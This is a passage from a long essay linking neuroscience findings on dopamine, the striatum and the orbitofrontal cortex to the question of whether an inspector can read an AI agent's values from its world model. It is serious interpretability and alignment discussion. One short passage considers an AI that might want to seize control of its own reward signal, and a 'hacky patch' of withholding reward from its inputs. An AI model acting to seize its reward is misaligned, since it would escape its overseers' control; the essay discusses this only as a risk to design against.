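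In the task, a mouse chose a left or right port, which led to an upper or lower port where it might get water. For one group, left led to the upper port on 80% of trials and to the lower port on the rest, while right did the reverse. The other group had the opposite arrangement. In some blocks the upper port gave water 80% of the time and the lower port 20%, in others the chances were reversed, and in others both were 50%. The mouse never saw a signal for the current block and had to infer it from where it found water.

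Eighteen mice completed about 181,000 trials. A reward after a common transition made a mouse more likely to repeat its choice, but a reward after a rare transition made it more likely to switch, which is sensible in this task. The choices alone couldn't show whether the mice were inferring a hidden state or learning a separate value for each port, but the dopamine responses could. When a mouse had just found water at the upper port and then reached the lower one, its dopamine response to the lower port was weaker. This would be expected if the mouse understood that only one port is good at a time, but not if it learned the ports' values separately.

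*Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018) reports another sign that dopamine errors depend on inference. Dopamine responses in mice didn't always increase with the size of the reward. This makes sense if a larger drop of water can lead a mouse to infer that it is in a situation with larger rewards, where it should have expected more.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to activate VTA dopamine neurons in seven mice when they learned the outcome of a trial. Although dopamine normally responds most strongly at this point, the light had no detectable effect on the next choice. The data were about 21 times more likely if the stimulation had no effect than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons in another seven mice didn't change their choices either. Both methods worked in other tests. For example, the stimulated mice poked a port to get the light, and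 light just after the left-or-right choice made them more likely to repeat that choice.

To explain the results, the researchers built a model from two neural networks. The first represents the frontal cortex and learns to predict the next observation. The second represents the basal ganglia and uses actor-critic learning to learn values and actions from the first network's activity and the current observation. Even after the researchers froze all the weights, the model still changed its choices when the better port changed.

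A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Let *b* be the probability that the upper port is currently the good one, and leave out the 50% blocks. A trained critic could compute

*V*(upper) = 0.2 + 0.6*b* and *V*(lower) = 0.8 − 0.6*b*.

At *b* = 0.5, both ports are worth 0.5. If the mouse finds water at the upper port, Bayes' rule raises *b* to 0.8. The upper port is now worth 0.68 and the lower port 0.32, although no weight in the critic has changed. The mouse should choose the side that usually leads to the upper port.

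The model also reproduced the effects of the light. A burst of dopamine after a left choice strengthens the tendency to choose left in that situation. A burst after the outcome strengthens the tendency to poke the upper port when it is lit, which does not affect the next choice between left and right.

This model is the clearest working example of the separation in the neuroscience literature covered here, because its frontal network learns only to predict while the other network learns what is worth pursuing. But the researchers built the separation into the model, so its success shows that this arrangement could explain the data, not that the brain uses it. The mice had also trained for weeks, so the results are weak evidence about how they first learned the task. The light targeted only VTA neurons, not the dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, which project directly to the dorsal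 striatum.

In this model, the preference for left or right can reverse because a latent changed, even though the critic stayed the same. Someone inspecting the model would therefore need to know the current latents as well as the critic's weights to predict the next choice. But the latent that changed represents which port is likely to give water, which is a fact about the world. The experiment didn't test what would change if the water itself became disgusting.

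Inference could also explain part of Pan-Vazquez and colleagues' results. Their tone signaled which direction was probably better, so the mice could have used it to make their next choice without learning new action values. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues didn't design the task to distinguish between models of learning.

### Predictions and habits in the striatum

The striatum may also encode knowledge unrelated to value. In *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain*, Pauli, Gentile and colleagues (2019) scanned 25 people as they saw two abstract images in sequence and then received juice or a neutral liquid. The second images swapped outcomes between sessions, so a computer program couldn't identify an image just by recognising brain activity linked to juice.

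Across the whole group, the program could not predict the second image or its value from activity in any part of the striatum during the first image. But it predicted identity better from the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, in people who knew more about which image followed which (*r* = 0.64). It predicted value better from the ventral striatum in people whose liking for the images had changed more in line with the outcomes (*r* = 0.58). These correlations are suggestive evidence that the caudate holds some of what a world model would contain, but they would be more convincing if the program had also succeeded across the whole group.

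Dopamine may help train associations that don't involve reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to reward. Dopamine release in both the accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum correlated with errors in predicting these cues. So a dopamine signal in the striatum isn't enough to show that the synapses it changes store value.

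Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) report in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* that a dopamine signal can teach actions without reference to reward. The signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what an animal did and what it was expected to do. Suppose a synapse with strength *h* predicts that a mouse will turn right when it hears a tone, and each right turn changes *h* by 0.5 × (1 − *h*). Starting from 0, the strength rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three turns, whether or not any of them earns a reward. Because this strength reflects a habit, it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that the mouse places a high value on turning right.

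## Orbitofrontal cortex: stored value or a map for computing it

Greenstreet and colleagues' habit signal shows that the striatum can hold something that looks like value but isn't. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) presents the opposite problem. Byrnes puts most of the world model in the cortex, yet the firing of many OFC neurons tracks how much an animal wants what is on offer. If the weights that compute value are in the OFC, the boundary between cortex and striatum is the wrong place to separate knowledge from value.

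Neuroscientists have three main explanations for value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). The OFC may compute the value of each option so that the animal can choose. It may hold a map of the task, which the brain uses to work out value when needed. Or its value signals may mainly help the animal learn, while other areas make the choice.

### Choosing between juices

The best evidence that the OFC computes value comes from experiments in which monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple, the two offers are worth the same to it, and an experimenter can use this ratio to put every offer on the same scale. A neuron that fires equally for both offers tracks their value to the monkey rather than their taste or amount.

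Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types of OFC neurons in monkeys choosing between two juices. Offer value cells track the value of one of the juices, chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey picks, and taste cells signal which juice it picks. Their activity doesn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appears or where the monkey must look to choose it. Other experiments found OFC neurons that combine the amount of juice with its probability, its delay or the effort of getting it. In another laboratory, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found many neurons that encode the difference in value between two options once the monkey has seen both.

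Electrical stimulation, unlike recording, can show that the monkey uses these signals. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments that causally link offer values in the OFC to choice. In them, a low current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices in a predictable direction, while a high current made choices more erratic.

The predicted bias depends on *range adaptation*, in which a neuron spreads its firing over the range of values currently on offer. If grape offers range from 0 to 10 units of value and apple offers from 0 to 5, an extra spike stands for twice as much value in a grape neuron as in an apple neuron. Stimulating both groups equally should therefore favour grape. Across 96 sessions with two monkeys, stimulation did tend to favour the juice with the wider range. This would be hard to explain if the neurons only reflected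 a decision made elsewhere. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison between offers without altering their values.

So the activity of these neurons affects choice, at least in monkeys. But stimulation doesn't show where value is stored, because it changes activity and value is stored in weights. If the amygdala, for example, computed the value of grape juice and passed it to the OFC, stimulating the OFC would still bias choices.

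Rodent experiments conflict on whether the OFC is necessary for such choices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, gave mice a version of the juice task and found that inactivating the lateral OFC severely disrupted their choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that inactivating the medial OFC in rats had no effect on choice, as they had already found for the lateral OFC. The inactivation did disrupt another behaviour that depends on the medial OFC, so the method was working. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the ventrolateral OFC and the dorsomedial striatum for their task, and that relevant activity in the two areas was strikingly similar. This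 similarity makes it harder to argue that one area holds knowledge and the other holds value.

### When the animal has had enough

Feeding an animal until it is full changes the value of a food within about an hour without changing the food. In the late 1980s, Edmund Rolls and colleagues recorded from single neurons while monkeys drank glucose solution until they refused more. Neurons in the primary taste cortex responded to glucose about as strongly throughout. Neurons in part of the OFC responded less and less to glucose, but kept much more of their response to foods the monkeys hadn't been eating. The OFC receives direct input from the primary taste cortex, as *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* notes. The response in the taste cortex looks like a latent that stays the same while its evaluation, one step later in the OFC, changes.

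However, the response can fall without any synaptic weight changing. Let *x* be the taste cortex's response to glucose and *h* the monkey's remaining appetite for it, and suppose an OFC neuron's response is *hx*. As the monkey drinks, *h* falls from 1 to 0 while *x* stays at 1, so the neuron's response disappears. The change comes from a second input, which carries information about the state of the body. The recordings are good evidence that the OFC carries current value, but they don't show whether the circuit that combines taste with appetite is in the OFC or in a region that sends signals to it.

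Devaluation experiments test whether an animal can use this change to choose. A typical version has three steps:

1. A monkey learns that some objects have peanuts under them and others have raisins.
2. It eats as many peanuts as it wants.
3. It chooses between pairs of objects, one of each type, with the food out of sight.

A healthy monkey now mostly chooses the objects that hide raisins. It has had no chance to learn that the peanut objects have become less rewarding, so a simple critic would still give them the value they had when the monkey was hungry. The monkey has to combine what it knows about each object with what it currently wants:

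*V*(object) = Σ *P*(food | object) × *u*(food)

*P*(food | object) is the probability that the object hides a particular food, and *u* is how much the monkey wants that food now. Suppose *u* is 1 for peanuts and 0.8 for raisins before the meal. If eating lowers *u* for peanuts to 0.1, the value of the peanut objects immediately falls from 1 to 0.1, and the raisin objects become the better choice.

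Monkeys with OFC lesions adjust their choices much less. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai emphasise that this deficit follows damage to the central OFC or the amygdala, but not to the medial OFC, the hippocampus or several other frontal areas. They take this as evidence that the central OFC and the amygdala are indispensable for computing value.

The details fit the map explanation at least as well. According to the same review, monkeys with these lesions still get full, have normal basic preferences between foods, and learn to tell rewarded objects from unrewarded ones. If the OFC were the only place that stored *u*, the lesions should also disrupt preferences between foods. They don't, so the missing part is more likely the link from the object to a particular food, or the step that multiplies *P* by *u*. *P* is knowledge about the world, but the multiplication uses both knowledge and value, and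 the experiment doesn't show where the brain does it.

### A map of the task

Robert Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the OFC holds a *cognitive map* of the task, a representation of the task's possible situations and how they lead to one another. Their evidence came largely from lesions and inactivation. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) support a similar view in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*. They point out that animals don't need the OFC for simple behaviour based on values they have experienced directly, which would be strange if its main job were to signal value. In their view, value is only one of the outcomes the OFC helps to predict.

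*Foundations of human spatial problem solving* (Zarr and Brown, 2023) shows how value could be computed from a map. People in a brain scanner had to fetch a key and then open a treasure chest, with the locations changing between trials. The paper's computer model spreads activity backwards from the goal along the routes that lead to it, so places nearer the goal get higher values. If satiety switches off a goal, the value of every place changes at once, without retraining. Activity patterns in the OFC resembled those in the parts of the model that represent the goal and these values. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the correlations were tiny, peaking at about 0.03 and 0.04, and patterns in the visual cortex matched the same two parts.

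In *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, Elston and Wallis (2025) tested the map idea more directly. They taught two monkeys that the value of a picture depended on a cue shown beforehand. After a cue for state A, choosing the picture of a lollipop earned four drops of apple juice and choosing the picture of a postbox earned one. After a cue for state B, the amounts were reversed. The cues changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so the monkeys couldn't succeed by repeating whatever had just worked. They chose the better picture at least 93% of the time.

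Hippocampal neurons signalled the state when the cue appeared, but OFC neurons did not signal it until the monkey had to choose. Between the cue and the choice, slow rhythms in the two areas became synchronised, and the timing suggested that information was flowing from the hippocampus to the OFC. Many OFC neurons then encoded value in one state but not in the other.

Elston and Wallis described each area's value code as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. Going from state A to state B rotated this direction by an average of 34° in the hippocampus and 77° in the OFC. In state B, a readout aligned with the value direction from state A would pick up cos 34°, or about 83%, of the value signal in the hippocampus, but only cos 77°, or about 22%, in the OFC. Statistical decoders trained in one state were also much less accurate when tested in the other.

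The result counts against a single, universal value scale in the OFC. Elston and Wallis think it also counts against the strict map view, because the hippocampus, not the OFC, represented the state when the cue appeared. They suggest that the hippocampus keeps track of the states and the OFC uses them to work out value. But the only reward was apple juice, so a neuron that follows value in this task might encode only how many drops to expect, which a monkey that hated apple juice could also know.

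### Value signals that help learning

Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, gave rats a task much like the one Blanco-Pozo and colleagues gave mice. Again, the first choice, between two "choice ports", only made one of two "outcome ports" more likely to light up. The rat had to visit whichever outcome port lit up, so the ports it chose between were different from the ports it learned about.

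The researchers' model of the rats' behaviour keeps these values apart. It learns *V*(*o*), the value of each outcome port, from the water the rat receives. It then calculates the value of each choice port *c* from the known probabilities:

*Q*(*c*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *c*) *V*(*o*)

If the OFC drives choice, its neurons should follow the *Q* values. But when coding was strongest, only 7% of the 477 recorded units (single neurons or small clusters) followed the difference in value between the choice ports, and 13% followed the value of the port the rat chose. The value of the outcome port affected the firing of 36%.

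Miller and colleagues then silenced the OFC with light in nine rats. Silencing it from the end of one trial's reward until the next choice had no detectable effect on how well the rats planned, but silencing it while they learned the outcome made the next choice worse. The latest reward influenced that choice about as much as usual, but rewards from the two trials before it had less influence.

The model explains this by weighting old value and new reward separately. Suppose a port's new value is normally 0.6 times its old value plus 0.4 times the reward, which is 1 for water and 0 for none. Raising the old value from 0.2 to 0.8 then raises the new value by 0.36, and getting water raises it by 0.4. If silencing the OFC lowers the factor of 0.6 to 0.3, the effect of the old value falls to 0.18, while the effect of water stays at 0.4. The rat still learns from the latest result but partly forgets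 its earlier expectation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the OFC supplies the animal's expectations to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

If this is right, the OFC carries values that another area uses as an input to learning, and the values that guide choice lie elsewhere. But it would be wrong to extend this to every task. Miller and colleagues acknowledge the tension with the juice experiments and with studies in which inactivating the OFC after learning impaired choices. To reconcile the findings, they suggest that the OFC may help whenever an animal updates its strategy, which happens between trials in their task but might happen just before a choice in others. For example, they cite work showing that rats normally change their choices after eating their fill of one flavour, and that silencing the OFC impairs this change.

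I think the most plausible common thread is that animals seem to need the OFC when they have to work out a value afresh from what they know about a particular outcome, and much less when they can rely on a value they have already learned. This fits the devaluation results, but it doesn't obviously explain why inactivating the OFC disrupts well-practised juice choices in mice.

### The case against value in the brain

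All three explanations assume that the brain represents value. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can compute economic value when it has to, but doubt that it does so by default. By economic value they mean the worth of a single item on one numerical scale that covers food, water, leisure and everything else. This is different from a critic's *V*.

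Hayden and Niv argue in part that animals can choose without such a scale. Someone choosing a flat might compare rents and pick the cheapest, and consider the area only if the rents are similar. Reinforcement-learning agents can also learn which action to take without learning what each is worth. In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and an actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

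They cite an experiment in which people seem to have learned this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to choose the losing one, which was worth less but had been the right choice in its own pair.

Hayden and Niv also argue that neurons can appear to encode value when they encode something else, such as attention, planned movements or the identity of an option. If three options are worth 3, 2 and 1, a neuron that fires only for the best one has a correlation of 0.87 with value, even though it encodes only that option's identity. The correlation is −0.87 for a neuron that fires only for the worst option and 0 for one that fires only for the middle option. Recordings from the OFC do show a mix of positive, negative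 and absent correlations with value.

Some OFC neurons respond weakly to an option when the alternative is better and strongly when the alternative is worse. To Hayden and Niv, these responses seem to reflect a preference between the options, which is the result of comparing them rather than an input to the comparison. They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a true numerical scale, two cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one cue that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this.

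Some of these points have replies. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already attributed the apparent preference signals to range adaptation. They cite recordings in which neurons encoding the value of one juice did so regardless of which other juice was on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences don't shift when the range of values changes, so the brain must correct for the adaptation somewhere before the choice.

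Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also point to people with OFC damage, who are more likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single scale of value can produce this cycle, so the damage may have disrupted such a scale. The stimulation experiments show that OFC signals influence choices, but they don't fully rebut Hayden and Niv's argument, because stimulating neurons that encode preference would also bias choices. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021) take the opposite position to Hayden and Niv in *Bridging across functional models*, published in the same journal issue, and describe the OFC as a "value-making neural network".

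The outcome of this dispute matters less than it might seem for the separation of knowledge from value. Hayden and Niv do not object to a critic that learns how much reward to expect from a situation. If they are right, the main consequence is that an animal may store more of what it has learned about good and bad in its actor, as tendencies to act, and less as values assigned to individual items.

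### Value signals across the brain

Many brain areas besides the OFC have value signals. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, list studies that found them in the ventral striatum, the amygdala, the parietal and premotor cortex, and even the primary visual cortex.

Stott and Redish consider three reasons why several brain areas carry value signals. The areas might all do the same computation, but this is unlikely because their signals differ in detail. Value might adjust signals that have another purpose, for instance by making neurons respond more strongly to a sight that predicts reward. Or the brain might have several decision-making systems that each compute value differently. Lesion studies in rats provide some evidence for this last possibility. They suggest that the ventral striatum matters whenever the animal compares values, as with one apple against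 three, while the OFC matters only when the type of reward differs, as with apples against oranges.

The distinction between stored and carried value makes the list less puzzling. A neuron in the visual cortex that fires more for a rewarded shape carries value, perhaps only because the animal attends more to that shape, and few people would look for the animal's goals there.

The timing of value signals hints at where they start. In a monkey experiment, they appeared in the ventral striatum before the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area next to the OFC. Stott and Redish had found the same order in rats deliberating at a choice point, with signals appearing in the striatum before the OFC. We would expect this order if the striatum evaluates options and the cortex receives the result through the loop between them. But a third area could also produce this order by sending value signals to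 both, with a longer delay to the cortex.

### What an inspector would see

Suppose an engineer builds a machine with a component like the OFC, and an inspector studies the machine only by generating images and predictions from the latents in its artificial cortex. The inspector will miss different things depending on whether the engineer designed that component to store value or to hold a map for computing it.

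If the component computes value, part of the evaluator is inside the cortex, and the inspector would be wrong to assume that everything there is knowledge. She wouldn't discover her mistake through generation, because a peanut looks the same to a hungry machine as to a full one. She would have to find the weights that combine the peanut latent with the machine's current needs.

She would learn more from a machine whose component holds a map. She could generate what the machine predicts is under each object, or how much juice it predicts after each cue, and these predictions are much of what determines its choices. She would still lack *u*, the machine's current desire for each outcome. She would also have to generate predictions in every context that matters, since a lollipop that predicts four drops of juice in one state predicts only one in another.

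In a machine that uses the component for learning, the latents might carry a value that the inspector could read with a suitable decoder. This could mislead her more than finding nothing, because the value would be what the machine had expected from its last outcome, while its next choice would depend on values in another component.

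## How value gets back into the latents

Nobody can yet say where knowledge ends and evaluation begins in the orbitofrontal cortex. The two are easier to separate in a program because the critic has its own weights, but the world model can still contain information about value. Training can make its latents encode reward, and an agent can learn facts about its own feelings and tastes just as it learns facts about other things. An inspector who generates samples from such a world model may therefore see something that looks like value, and must work out whether it is the value the agent currently acts on.

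### Latents shaped by reward

The latents have limited capacity, so training determines what they encode. Suppose a latent with a single entry has to represent photographs of cakes in a room. If it is trained only on reconstruction error, the entry will probably encode the colour of the wallpaper, which covers most of the pixels, whereas training only on the critic's error will make it encode the amount of cream.

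In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) places world models on a spectrum from those that reconstruct pixels to *value-equivalent* models such as MuZero's, which only have to predict quantities like reward and value correctly. Kim argues that a latent can predict future observations well but lose a distinction that affects reward, and that a latent good enough for control can lack the detail needed for a realistic picture.

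Video Pinball, an Atari game, may be a real case of the wallpaper problem. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) found in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* that DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, did unusually badly at it. They suspect the cause is the ball, which is the most important object in the game but fills only one pixel, so a model can reconstruct the screen almost perfectly without it.

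*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) removes reconstruction from DreamerV3's training signal. Its latents learn instead from predicting rewards, values, whether the episode continues, and which action the agent just took. Predicting the action helps when rewards are very rare, because it gives the latents something else to learn from. Without batch normalisation in the network, the latents could collapse to a constant that contained no information. Burchi and Timofte report that when they replaced the background of a control task with unrelated real-world video, MuDreamer learned to separate the relevant details from the rest, while DreamerV3 focused on the background.

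Burchi and Timofte could still produce images from MuDreamer's latents by training a decoder behind a stop-gradient, which kept the decoder's training from changing the latents. Given five frames of context, the model predicted 59 more, and the decoded frames looked about as accurate as Dreamer's.

An inspector could learn something about value from such a decoder, because training probably didn't push the latents to keep whatever the decoder can't draw. If it draws the cream sharply and the wallpaper as a blur, the cream presumably mattered. But, as with the two agents that shared a world model, the picture doesn't show whether cream is good or bad.

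MuDreamer's world model also predicts value directly, but the actor learns from a separate critic, so an inspector still has to examine that critic. The world model's value predictor learns from stored experience, some of which older versions of the actor collected, while the critic learns from imagined sequences in which the current actor chooses the actions. The two estimates could therefore disagree. MuZero is simpler in this respect, since it searches through possible futures using its model's own value predictions. Its latents have no decoder, but its value output helps determine its actions.

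### Stopping the gradients

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues tested how much agents need reward to shape their latents. They trained DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games and blocked either the reward gradients or the image gradients from reaching the latents.

| Gradients stopped | Games better | Games worse | Games tied | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 0.24 |
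| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.01 |

The average score is the agent's share of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game. A tie means the scores were within 5% of each other. The agent learned almost nothing without image gradients, while stopping the reward gradients made little difference on most games. Hafner and colleagues suggest that stopping the reward gradients helped on some games because latents that aren't tuned to past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

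The difference in size between the two signals probably explains much of this. DreamerV2 shrinks each frame to 64 × 64 pixels, so every step provides 4,096 pixel errors but only one reward error.

The result depends partly on how the agent is scored. When the researchers instead measured its scores against a professional player's, without a cap, stopping the reward gradients cut the mean from 11.33 to 6.18. They warn that this mean depends mostly on a few games in which the professional did badly, but reward gradients may have mattered a good deal in some of those games. The experiment also doesn't test gradients from the critic, since DreamerV2 never lets these reach its world model.

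DreamerV3 does pass some of the critic's error back into the latents. In an ablation on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped the reward and value gradients together and compared the result with stopping the reconstruction gradients. Performance again depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a reproduction of Dreamer 4 with 350 million parameters on video and actions from 200 simulated control tasks, without rewards. They then trained two copies of this world model for another 30,000 steps. Only one copy also learned to predict reward, with gradients flowing back into the part of the model that predicts the next latent.

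Hansen and Wang found no significant difference between the copies with and without reward. The predicted video beat a repeat-the-last-frame baseline by 3.14 decibels with reward and 3.01 without. Shuffling the actions multiplied the prediction error by 1.62 with reward and 1.67 without, so both copies relied on the actions about equally.

This model keeps the original Dreamer 4's one-way agent tokens, whose activations can't affect the rest of the sequence. But gradients can still change the weights that the agent tokens share with the other tokens.

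All three experiments measured performance or prediction, not how much value the latents contain. Reward could have changed Hansen and Wang's latents without making the video better or worse. Latents that never received a reward gradient can also carry value, as with the candles, because they represent things that correlate with reward. The ablations do support the practical conclusion that, in agents like these, an engineer can usually stop reward from shaping the latents without losing much performance. The loss may be larger when the important things are small or rare, like the pinball.

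### Feelings as something to predict

People can sense sweetness, nausea and pleasure, so their world models can learn to predict them. Someone who imagines eating a cake can also imagine enjoying it. An engineer could give a machine a similar ability by including reward among the observations its world model has to predict. The model would then generate a predicted reward along with each imagined outcome.

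According to Byrnes, an agent wants that feeling for its own sake only if it also forms a concept of reward and credit assignment attaches positive valence to that concept. He thinks almost all people want to feel good to some extent but also care about other things.

Suppose that an agent's critic computes

*V* = 0.4*f* + 0.6*h*,

where *f* is how good the agent expects to feel and *h* is how happy it expects its sister to be. A drug would give *f* = 1 and *h* = 0, for a value of 0.4. A visit to the sister would give *f* = 0.3 and *h* = 1, for a value of 0.72. An inspector who ranked the options by generated feeling would predict that the agent takes the drug, but it visits its sister. The feelings she generated were accurate, and they did contribute to the decision. She was missing the weights.

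One of Byrnes's readers suggested leaving reward out of the world model's inputs. The reader argued that people are clearly aware of their own reward, so the brain presumably supplies it to the world model, but that a programmer doesn't have to. An AI with no variable for its reward couldn't want to seize control of it. The reader called this a "hacky patch" and admitted it would fail if the AI started reading its own memory.

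Withholding the input could probably also fail less dramatically. A capable agent might notice that its tastes change after certain events and work out that something is training it. Byrnes had suggested a different and harder approach: find the concept of feeling good inside the world model and disconnect it from the thought assessors. The agent could then predict its feelings without pursuing them. This would also suit the inspector better, since withholding the input removes something she could otherwise generate and compare with the critic.

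### "I like cake"

A person also learns what she likes by watching herself and listening to what others say about her. The belief "I like cake" is then stored in her world model with her other beliefs. Generation could easily reveal it, for instance if she imagines looking at a dessert menu and sees herself choose the cake.

Such beliefs can be out of date. One of Byrnes's readers described a brother who liked mushrooms as a child. He ate some at a restaurant, got carsick on a mountain road later that day, and hated them from then on. If asked before he next saw a mushroom on his plate, he might well have said he still liked them.

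Other preferences never become beliefs. When Byrnes first got a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while, credit assignment attached value to reaching for the phone, and he found himself doing it without knowing why. Anyone who examined only his beliefs about himself would have missed this preference.

Sometimes a person's world model contains no judgment about an idea until someone asks for one. Byrnes discusses a survey in which some people described the existence of beautiful things as a goal in itself, even if the things were deep underground where no conscious being would ever see them. He thinks many people would say they had never thought about this and needed a moment. On his theory, they have to think the thought and find out how their evaluators respond. If so, their answers come from their evaluators, and their world models can then store them.

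Beliefs about oneself can also affect choices. A tourist who can't read most of a menu might order the cake because she knows she usually likes cake. If an agent's critic gives weight to a latent that means "this is something I like", that belief contributes to the value the agent acts on. Byrnes also expects smart people and AGIs to smooth out contradictions among their preferences once they notice them, which requires some knowledge of what the preferences are. Whether a particular belief affects choices in this way depends on the weights applied to it, which generation doesn't show.

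### What the agent chooses to learn about

Even if no reward gradient reaches the latents, an agent's values affect what it experiences, and the world model learns from that experience. Someone who loves cake will eventually have separate latents for sponge, custard and ganache, while a person who can't bear to open her bank statements may have only a vague idea of her debts. In Byrnes's theory, the same should happen with thoughts, since the brain drops those with low valence before they develop very far.

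Hansen and Wang found that a world model's performance depends strongly on who collected its data. They adapted their model to new tasks using 50 recordings per task, made either by an expert policy trained to maximise reward or by people playing freely. On recordings of human play, the model adapted with human data beat the repeated-frame baseline by 5.58 decibels, and the one adapted with expert data beat it by 3.04. On expert recordings, the model adapted with expert data did better, but by a smaller margin (2.64 decibels above the baseline, compared with 2.20).

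An inspector might therefore look for an agent's values in the gaps in what it has learned. Generated images are a poor guide to these gaps, because a model can produce convincing images of things it hasn't learned. When Hansen and Wang's encoder receives an unfamiliar maze, for example, the decoder may draw the agent and the goal in the right places but add the walls of a maze from the training data. Hansen and Wang found a better signal by decoding a predicted latent, encoding the result again, and measuring how far the new latent was from the original. After they corrected for the amount of motion in the scene, the correlation between this distance and the error in the predicted video was about 0.80 in magnitude.

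Such a method can show where the model knows little, but not why. In the original training set, 20 of the tasks supplied 26% of the frames, mostly because Atari episodes are long, not because anyone preferred those tasks. Similarly, a person might know a lot about cake because she loves eating it, inspects food for a living or has a dangerous allergy.

### Preferences written as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, puts preferences into the generative model on purpose. The standard form has no separate reward. An agent that likes cake has a model that assigns high probability to observing cake, and it acts to make its observations match the model.

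For a single step ahead, the agent scores each policy π by its *expected free energy* and chooses the lowest:

*G*(π) = *D*[*Q*(*o* | π) ‖ *P*(*o* | *C*)] + E[*H*(*P*(*o* | *s*))]

*Q*(*o* | π) is the probability of each observation *o* if the agent follows the policy, and *P*(*o* | *C*) is the probability that its preferences *C* give to the same observation. The first term, usually called *risk*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second:

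*D* = Σ *Q*(*o* | π) ln [*Q*(*o* | π) / *P*(*o* | *C*)]

The second term, *ambiguity*, is the average uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state *s*. It pushes the agent towards situations where observations reliably indicate the state.

Suppose two agents can observe only cake or no cake, and each can always tell which state it is in, so the ambiguity is zero. One agent's preferences give cake a probability of 0.9, and the other's give it 0.1.

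| Policy | Chance of cake | *G* for the cake lover | *G* for the cake hater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the bakery | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Stay at home | 0.1 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Go to a shop that always has cake | 1 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The cake lover goes to the bakery, and the cake hater stays at home. The cake lover slightly prefers the bakery to the shop that never runs out, because the risk is lowest when the agent gets cake exactly 90% of the time, and always getting cake counts as a small mismatch. The probabilities in *C* are therefore not quite the same as amounts of reward.

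In this design, the inspector can see what an agent values by generating samples, but she has to draw them from the right distribution, *P*(*o* | *C*). The cake lover's model then produces cake nine times in ten, and the cake hater's produces it once in ten. If she instead generates what the cake lover expects to see on a day at home, she will get cake only once in ten samples, the same as from the cake hater.

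So the second claim of the thesis, that generation cannot show value, is false for agents built this way. The first claim holds up better than one might expect, because programmers commonly store *C* as a list of numbers separate from the weights that link states to observations, and could reverse the agent's preferences by editing only that list.

Preferences over observations also can't easily express wishes about things nobody will ever observe, such as a wish for beautiful things to exist deep underground. An engineer could define the preferences over states instead, but then the inspector would have to decode those states to see what the agent preferred.

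### World knowledge inside a critic

A critic can also store facts about the world. If the bakery moves to another street, the old door no longer leads to cake. A critic that gave the door a high value now has to lower that value, even though the reward for eating cake hasn't changed. Its weights must therefore have stored the fact that the door led to cake, along with how good cake is.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how much of this knowledge an outsider can sometimes recover. They studied agents that learn *Q-values*, the expected future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state, for several goals. For an action *a* in state *s* and a goal *g*, these satisfy

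*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*r*(*s*′, *g*) + γ*V*(*s*′, *g*)].

Ordinary Q-learning learns values that fit the probabilities *P* set by the environment. Letcher and colleagues' method, *P-learning*, instead keeps the agent's values fixed, starts with a guess at *P* (the world model), and adjusts it until both sides of the equation agree.

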